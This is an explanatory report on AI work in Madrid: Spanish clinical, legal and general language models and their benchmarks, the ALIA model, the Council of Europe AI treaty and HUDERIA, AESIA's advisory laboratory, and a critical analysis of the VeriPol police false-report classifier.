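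The new model, RigoBERTa Clinical, averaged an F1 score of 0.900 on 11 sets of medical texts, compared with 0.889 for RigoBERTa 2 and 0.867 for the best rival clinical model. A model scores 1 only if it finds everything it should and marks nothing else. RigoBERTa Clinical was best or joint best on nine of the sets.

About two-thirds of the model's average gain over RigoBERTa 2 comes from a single test, which uses texts from LivingNER, a competition about species and pathogens. Nearly half of the training corpus comes from the same competition, so the model may have been trained on some of the test documents, although without the correct labels. On the other ten tests, the average gain is only about 0.004. On one of these, which consists mostly of tweets, the model did slightly worse than RigoBERTa 2, probably because the clinical training had made it worse at handling informal Spanish.

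The legal work belongs to INESData, a project that the Politécnica leads with money from the Spanish government and the EU recovery fund. The IIC built the project's language resources. *3CEL* (Aldama García, Marsà Morales and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 373 public tenders from the Madrid region in which annotators marked the important clauses. A lawyer proposed 72 kinds of information, and the team kept 19, such as price, duration and the penalty for delay. Two linguists marked each tender independently. Their agreement averaged 0.61 on a strict measure that requires the same category and exactly the same stretch of text, so even trained people often disagreed about where a clause began or ended.

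The team fine-tuned four encoders to find the clauses. One was MEL, which INESData had made by training the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa-large further on Spanish legal text. MEL scored 0.72 with 18 categories and 0.84 with the 15 most common, while XLM-RoBERTa-large scored 0.73 and 0.83. MEL reached good results earlier in training, but the extra legal text made almost no difference to the final scores. RoBERTalex, an earlier model for Spanish legal text, scored only 0.38 and 0.47. The collection of marked tenders may prove more useful than MEL, because researchers can use it to train and test later models.

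### How researchers test Spanish

The easiest way to make a Spanish test is to translate an English one by machine. In *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, a study by the Politécnica, UAM and the volunteer network SomosNLP, Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the results. They translated 1,194 MMLU questions with Microsoft's Azure Translator and gave GPT-4 both versions. GPT-4 got 13.9% of the philosophy questions wrong in English and 21.3% wrong in Spanish.

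Across three subjects, GPT-4 answered 69 questions correctly in English but wrongly in Spanish. Experts found translation problems in 59 of them. In one, about English landscape painters, the translator had turned the correct answer, John Constable, into "Juan Alguacil" ("alguacil" means constable), and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds. After the researchers corrected the translations, GPT-4 answered 34 of the 69 correctly. About half of these errors therefore came from the translation, though a few answers may have changed by chance.

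Pedro Reviriego and Javier Conde at the Politécnica, with co-authors, have also used tests originally written in Spanish. In *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), they asked models to identify the real words in a mixture of real and invented ones. All seven models recognised at least 96% of the real Spanish words. But GPT-4 rejected only 82% of the invented ones, Llama-70B 14% and Mistral-7B none, while in English every model rejected at least 85%. A model that accepts every word scores 100% on the real ones, so a test without invented words would have missed the problem. *How many words does ChatGPT know?* (2023) tested vocabulary on a much larger scale, with 91,168 words from the Spanish academy's dictionary.

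TELEIA, a test that the Politécnica and UAM helped develop, resembles the exams for foreigners learning Spanish. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Tests of Spanish as a Foreign Language* (2024), no model's grammar reached C1, the second-highest European level. That result doesn't show how current models perform, and even the January 2026 edition of the models' answers, *Leaderboard Spanish Language Benchmark for Artificial Intelligence Models (TELEIA)*, covers only eight models, none newer than 2024.

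Researchers at UNED, Spain's national distance university in Madrid, directly compare how language models perform in English and Spanish. Their project, ODESIA (2024), runs under an agreement with the public body Red.es. It uses comparable tasks in both languages, such as detecting sexism or propaganda, and keeps the main test data private so that models can't have been trained on the answers.

On the ten main tasks, the best Spanish results average 0.61 and the best English ones 0.60, but these scores can't be compared directly because a task may happen to be easier in one language. The researchers estimate this difference in difficulty by running simple programs that know nothing about language on both versions, and then adjust the scores. On the ODESIA leaderboard, English then leads overall by 18% in one place and 20% in another. The gap on individual tasks runs from 71% in favour of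 English to 19% in favour of Spanish, so the average depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose and how they adjusted the scores.

The same leaderboard offers little evidence that models benefit from training mainly on Spanish. The best Spanish-only model averages 0.563 on the main Spanish tasks, while the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa-large averages 0.587. ODESIA's project summary also concludes that Spanish models do no better in Spanish than equivalent multilingual ones.

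Tests on UNED's exam questions suggest that the gap between English and Spanish performance shrinks as models improve. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (2024) tested 12 models on private questions in Spanish and in professional English translations. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, did slightly better in Spanish. Models with lower English scores tended to lose more in Spanish (the correlation between English score and gap was −0.87). The questions were originally written in Spanish, which may have given that version a small advantage.

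Spanish also differs between countries, and the available text does not reflect where Spanish speakers live. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) counts roughly 94 billion tokens by country, and slightly more than half come from Spain. Mexico has more than twice Spain's population but accounts for about 11%. A model can therefore do well on a test from Madrid and still miss words that are ordinary in Mexico or Honduras.

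### ALIA, the model from scratch

ALIA-40B has 40 billion parameters. According to datos.gob.es, its training took more than eight months on MareNostrum 5, the supercomputer in Barcelona, and used 6.9 trillion tokens. About 20% of the text is in Spanish, Catalan, Basque or Galician. This is a far larger share than usual, but even this model, designed for Spain, was trained mostly on text in other languages.

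A base model of this kind continues text but is not ready to answer requests. In December 2025 the government released ALIA 40B Instructed, which can hold a conversation. Its developers trained it on instructions adapted to Spanish society and culture, some produced by human translators and others generated by machine under supervision, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA by making model 40B Instructed* (2025).

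Madrid's universities have little visible part in building ALIA, which is centred on the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The ministry's announcement names María Grandury of the Politécnica, but only as a panel speaker. Madrid groups work with Barcelona on testing. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from the Politécnica, UC3M, the IIC and the Barcelona centre, among others, to compare models in the languages of Spain and Latin America. *The #Somos600M Project* (2024), an earlier stage of this effort, lists AQuAS and RagQuAS as donations from the IIC and TELEIA as one from the Politécnica.

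datos.gob.es argues that ALIA understands local expressions and cultural nuances better than a generic model, but gives no test results for this. Neither does the ministry. Salamandra's poor showing in the IIC's tests is a reason for doubt, although it is a much smaller model and the grading had the problems described above.

### Whether Spain needs its own models

Cost is a good argument for small models. Betancur recommends models with 7 to 12 billion parameters because they run on cheaper cloud machines. Santamaría Gómez and colleagues compressed RigoChat 2 by storing each parameter with fewer digits. One compressed version takes up 4.2 gigabytes instead of 15.2 and scored less than a point lower on their tests. It can run on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and no special AI processor.

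Running the model locally also helps with privacy, since a hospital could process its records without sending them to an outside company, but the same is true of the original Qwen or any other model it can download. Cost and privacy are reasons to prefer a small local model, but only extra accuracy justifies adapting one to Spanish. In the IIC's own tests the gain was about two points, and the grader may have favoured the adapted model.

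Control is a better argument for training from scratch. RigoChat 2's developers did not choose Qwen's training data, and a few hours of fine-tuning doesn't reveal what was in it. They also depend on Alibaba to keep releasing models. ALIA's developers know what their model was trained on and can choose the data for the next one. Whether this is worth months of supercomputer time is partly a political question, and ALIA could be worth having as insurance even if foreign models score higher.

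The best recent evidence on whether general models already serve Spain well comes from UNED. *To What Extent Is LLM Performance on Multiple-Choice Questions Driven by Data* (Sánchez Salido, Ghajari and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 11,881 questions in Spanish from final-year university exams in 104 courses. The questions came from a private archive, and the researchers searched the web for each one. Of the 287 possible matches they inspected by hand, only 18 came from sites that also gave answers. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of the models' success.

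The models did well overall, but much worse on Spain's laws, economy and social structure. They did better on questions about the English-speaking world, even though those questions were also in Spanish. The researchers conclude that the models lack knowledge of Spain rather than skill in Spanish. All five models date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may well be smaller now.

If the problem is missing knowledge, more training in good Spanish style will do little to fix it. ALIA might do better on these questions because its training text includes official bulletins and parliamentary records, and UNED's exams would be a good way to test this. But a general model that can look up the relevant law may not need to have learned it in training. For a lawyer or a public office, the useful comparison is between ALIA and a leading general model when both are given the official texts.

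## AI ethics as law, public advice and public use

"AI ethics" can mean principles, binding law or advice to governments. A principle such as "AI should be transparent" is not binding. A law can give someone who has lost a benefit the right to know that a program was involved and to challenge the decision. An adviser can recommend such a law to a minister, who can ignore the advice.

Researchers at UAM and the Politécnica develop ways to measure principles such as fairness in the laboratory. Mario Hernández Ramos, who teaches constitutional law at the Complutense, helped negotiate an international treaty on AI, and he and two professors from the Politécnica advise Spain's AI supervisor. Researchers from UC3M and the Complutense helped build VeriPol, a program that the Spanish police used to look for false robbery reports. VeriPol had good laboratory results but did not work well as a public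 service.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that works on human rights and democracy. It adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

According to La Moncloa, Hernández Ramos led Spain's delegation on the committee that drafted the treaty and coordinated several of the committee's working groups. He became its chair in September 2024, after the text was final. As chair he mainly oversaw HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system affects people's rights. The committee's mandate ended in 2025. Its successor, CDNET, elected him chair in April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026).

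The treaty places duties on states, which then have to pass laws or take other measures. It lists principles that resemble the European requirements for trustworthy AI: human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation (Council of Europe, 2024). If a system could significantly affect human rights, the state has to make sure that someone documents how it works and is used. Affected people should get enough information to contest a decision, and they must be able to complain to an authority. States also have to manage risks throughout a system's life and consider, but not necessarily impose, bans on uses that are incompatible with human rights.

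A state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that screens benefit claims. It has more freedom with other companies, such as a bank with its own credit model. For these, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but it can do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking other measures, and it must declare which.

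States don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law. The treaty doesn't cover national defence. It also doesn't cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Critics say these compromises weakened the treaty. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova examined the available negotiation documents and concluded that the negotiators had lowered the level of protection. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, welcomed the finished draft but noted that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

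In *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention*, Hernández Ramos defends the treaty as a universal framework. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the negotiations although they are not members of the Council of Europe, and he argues that the result sends a unified message across different legal cultures. He also calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy. He describes dilemmas in the drafting that "decisively shaped" the text, including how detailed and far-reaching it should be.

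The treaty's compromises are easier to explain than to justify. A treaty that the United States and Japan are willing to sign can hardly copy EU law, and a weaker rule in many countries may do more good than a strict one in a few. But that argument depends on countries outside the EU joining, and so far they have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

In late October 2026 the treaty was not in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including three members.

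Spain is not on the list because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to private actors through its AI Act, so the treaty will probably change little for a company in Madrid. Norway has promised to apply the principles to companies directly, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

### HUDERIA, step by step

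The treaty requires states to assess risks but doesn't prescribe a method. HUDERIA is an optional method based on a proposal from Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides it into four parts. Suppose a regional government wants a program that chooses which benefit claims its inspectors should check.

The team starts with a context-based risk analysis. It writes down what the program is for, what data it uses, who could be affected and how much a human will intervene. It then looks for risk factors in the area where the program will be used, in its design and in the plans for running it. A history of discrimination in benefit inspections would be one. Next, the team lists the possible harms and makes a first estimate of four things for each:

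- Scale: how serious the harm would be.
- Scope: how many people it would affect, and for how long.
- Reversibility: how far those people could get back to where they were.
- Probability: how likely the harm is.

The team also answers HUDERIA's "zero questions" about whether to build the program at all. These cover whether the existing inspection process would do the job better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the office has the staff and money to manage the risks. The team can then abandon the project, decide that the risks are too small for further assessment, or go on.

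In the second part, consultation, the team works out who has the most to lose and the least influence over the program, considers what its members may miss because of their backgrounds, and sets goals. It then chooses a method and carries out the consultation. Claimants might point out, for example, that an inspection delays a payment some families need for rent.

In the third part, the team uses what it has learned to work out how each harm could happen, looks for harms it missed and revises its four estimates. The fourth part is a mitigation plan that sets out what the office will do about each harm, in what order, and how people can get a remedy. The office then repeats the review as the program or its surroundings change.

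Under HUDERIA, teams should consider both rare, severe harms and frequent, minor ones, but they choose how to combine the estimates. Suppose a team rates scale and probability from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A rare error that makes a family lose its home scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a trivial delay that happens all the time scores 1 × 5 = 5. Another competent team could use a different method and reach the opposite decision about the same program.

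They may also use only some of the parts, or change their order. This flexibility makes HUDERIA easier to adopt but hard to use as a check on an office that has already decided to buy the program. In April 2026 its materials still lacked the detailed resources for consultation. In September 2026 the Council of Europe and the OECD held a HUDERIA training course on health in Paris for 30 participants.

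### Advice: AESIA's Ideas Laboratory

AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, is based in A Coruña. On 9 April 2026 it presented its Ideas Laboratory, a body for discussion rather than research. *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026), from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, set out four subjects for the laboratory's first year: the image and dignity of women, disinformation, the safety of children online, and work.

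The advisory committee has nine academics, three of them from Madrid, according to AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA*. The three are Hernández Ramos and, from the Politécnica, Claudio Feijóo and Asunción Gómez Pérez. The committee's non-academic members represent public and international bodies, business associations, trade unions, consumers and research groups. The chair, Senén Barro, is from the University of Santiago de Compostela.

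Feijóo works on technology policy and digital sovereignty, and has led a European project on AI in public services. He sits on the investment committee of SETT, the state's main fund for advanced technology companies. Gómez Pérez is a computer scientist who was the Politécnica's vice-rector for research from 2016 to 2024. The government appointed her to an expert group on AI and big data in 2018, and she has been a member of the government's AI advisory council since 2020.

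These advisers are well qualified, but governments have consulted some of them for years, and a small, familiar circle can miss things. Feijóo also advises AESIA, the agency that supervises AI, while helping to choose the state's technology investments. That experience may be useful to AESIA, provided he can step aside when the agency discusses a company the fund has invested in.

The ministry gave the Laboratory the task of reflecting and proposing initiatives. The ministry's announcement doesn't mention any power to make rules, investigate companies or impose fines, or any duty on AESIA to answer the Laboratory's proposals. It also doesn't specify a report or a date for one. The Laboratory is not separate from the government, because its management includes AESIA's president, who is also the secretary of state for AI. Its first year runs until April 2027, and a reasonable test will be whether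 it publishes its recommendations and AESIA explains which ones it accepts.

### VeriPol: looking for lies in police reports

People sometimes report a robbery that never happened, often to claim insurance on a phone. In *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2018) presented a program that estimates from the text alone whether a report is false. Lara Quijano-Sánchez worked at UC3M's big data institute, and Federico Liberatore worked both there and at the Complutense. Their co-authors were José Camacho-Collados of La Sapienza university in Rome and Miguel Camacho-Collados of the Spanish Interior Ministry.

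The researchers used 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, 534 labelled true and 588 false. An experienced police officer spent two years reviewing and classifying them, and the team discarded many whose classification was uncertain.

A program first reduced each word to its dictionary form and removed common words such as articles. It also removed the names of provinces and regions, because some police departments detected more false reports than others and the researchers did not want the model to learn that difference. It counted the remaining words, along with features such as the number of sentences. A statistical method called LASSO then discarded most of these features by setting their weights to zero. A second method, ridge logistic regression, set the final weights and kept them small, so that no single feature counted too much. The probability that a report is false is:

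p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Each x describes one feature of the report, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. As in RigoChat 2's training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The word "day" has a weight of 0.48, so if the other features put a report at 50%, the word's presence raises that to 62%. "Bus" has a weight of −0.52 and would lower it from 50% to 37%. References to insurance, a helmet or an attack from behind make a report look false, while a description of the attacker's face or a visit to a doctor makes it look true.

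VeriPol is therefore easy to interpret, but its reasons aren't necessarily good. A victim robbed from behind by a man in a motorcycle helmet can't describe his face. The victim might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the police would have believed the report if it had mentioned a bus.

### What 91% accuracy means

The researchers tested VeriPol on each of the 1,122 reports after training it on the other 1,121. It classified 91.5% of them correctly, catching 545 of the 588 false reports and wrongly flagging 52 of the 534 true ones (9.7%). Two police officers judged 659 of the reports from the text alone and were right 76% and 73% of the time, compared with 93% for VeriPol on the same reports.

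These figures measure agreement with the labels, which depended heavily on one officer's judgement. Leaving out the uncertain reports also made the test easier than real police work. It is also unclear from the paper whether the program selected its words again for each round of testing. If it selected them once from all 1,122 reports, each test report had already influenced the model, and the reported accuracy is probably too high.

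A bigger problem is that 52% of the reports in the sample were false. Suppose the police receive 1,000 reports, 100 of them false, and a classifier gets 91% of each kind right. It flags 91 of the false reports and 81 of the 900 true ones, so almost half of the people under suspicion have told the truth.

In general, if a share r of all reports is false, the probability that a flagged report really is false is:

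0.91r / (0.91r + 0.09(1 − r))

| False reports per 1,000 | False reports flagged | True reports flagged | Share of flagged reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 86 | 70% |
| 100 | 91 | 81 | 47% |
| 570 | 519 | 39 | 7% |

The first and last rows are close to two figures in the paper. Police proved 3.98% of Spain's robbery reports false in 2015. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the real share could be much higher, because 81% of robbery cases remained open and the department most successful at finding false reports had a rate of almost 58%. The official figure is surely too low, since some false reports go undetected. But an unsolved robbery is not evidence of a false report, and the rate in one exceptional department is weak evidence about the rest of Spain.

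The researchers recognised that flagging a true report as false was the more sensitive error. Most of these errors had probabilities close to 50%, so they advised officers to adjust the threshold or use the scores to decide which cases to look at first. A stricter threshold puts fewer honest people under suspicion but misses more false reports. The researchers also left every decision about an investigation to the police. In *Applications of Data Science in Policing*, Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados likewise presented VeriPol as a tool to support investigations.

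The best evidence for VeriPol comes from a trial in Murcia and Málaga in June 2017. Of the people officers questioned after VeriPol gave their reports a high probability of being false, 83.5% confessed. If the classifier was as accurate as the one in the table, that result would require about a third of the reports it examined to be false. Alternatively, the officers may have questioned only the most suspicious people. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues treat the figure as a minimum because some liars may not have confessed, but they don't allow for honest people who confess under pressure.

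During the trial, officers also closed several times as many false-report cases as in an average June. However, they reviewed all the open robbery cases from 2017 as well as the new ones, and visiting specialists in false reports helped them. A fair comparison would have needed other police stations with the same specialists and the same backlog, but without VeriPol.

### How the police used VeriPol, and why they stopped

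The police introduced VeriPol in 2018. It processed 49,702 complaints in 2019, and 2,338 of these led to cases for false reporting, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*. The police did not base those cases on VeriPol alone, so the number of cases doesn't measure how many lies it found. The article also quotes a ministry source who said VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20. At the error rate in the 2018 paper, VeriPol would have flagged nearly one true report in ten. Either the police used a stricter threshold, or the source meant confirmed cases, which were also about one in 20.

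Officers told AlgorithmWatch that many of them had no proper training and that they never write down exactly what a complainant says. A phrase that VeriPol treats as a sign of lying may therefore be the officer's own. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia report coordinated by Lucía Martínez Garay, makes the same criticism. By 2022 the police were using VeriPol on only 3,762 complaints a year.

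The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024, about a month after the Valencia report appeared. The Interior Ministry said this was because VeriPol's results were not valid in court, according to *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), an article by the Spanish investigative newsroom Civio. This is an odd reason, because VeriPol was supposed to guide investigations, not provide evidence. The EU had adopted its AI Act that year, with stricter requirements for lie detectors, but the ministry did not give this as a reason.

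Civio had asked for technical details in February 2023. The ministry refused, and after Spain's transparency council ordered it to release the information, it supplied only links to press releases. It later refused to provide figures on VeriPol's use. The researchers had been much more open. Their paper gives the method, the error counts and the weights, but it lists the words only in English translation, and the researchers did not provide the Spanish list when Civio asked for it. Civio's article includes no reply from them to the Valencia criticisms.

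If the Framework Convention had been in force, it would have covered VeriPol, because the police are a public authority and a robbery report is not normally a matter of national security. A complainant flagged by VeriPol would have had a good argument for seeing enough information to contest the result. HUDERIA's questions about data quality and staff training would have raised two of the Valencia report's main criticisms before the launch. To estimate probability carefully, the police would also have had to work out how many honest victims they would suspect. Neither the treaty nor HUDERIA sets a limit on that number, so the ministry would still have had to choose and justify one.
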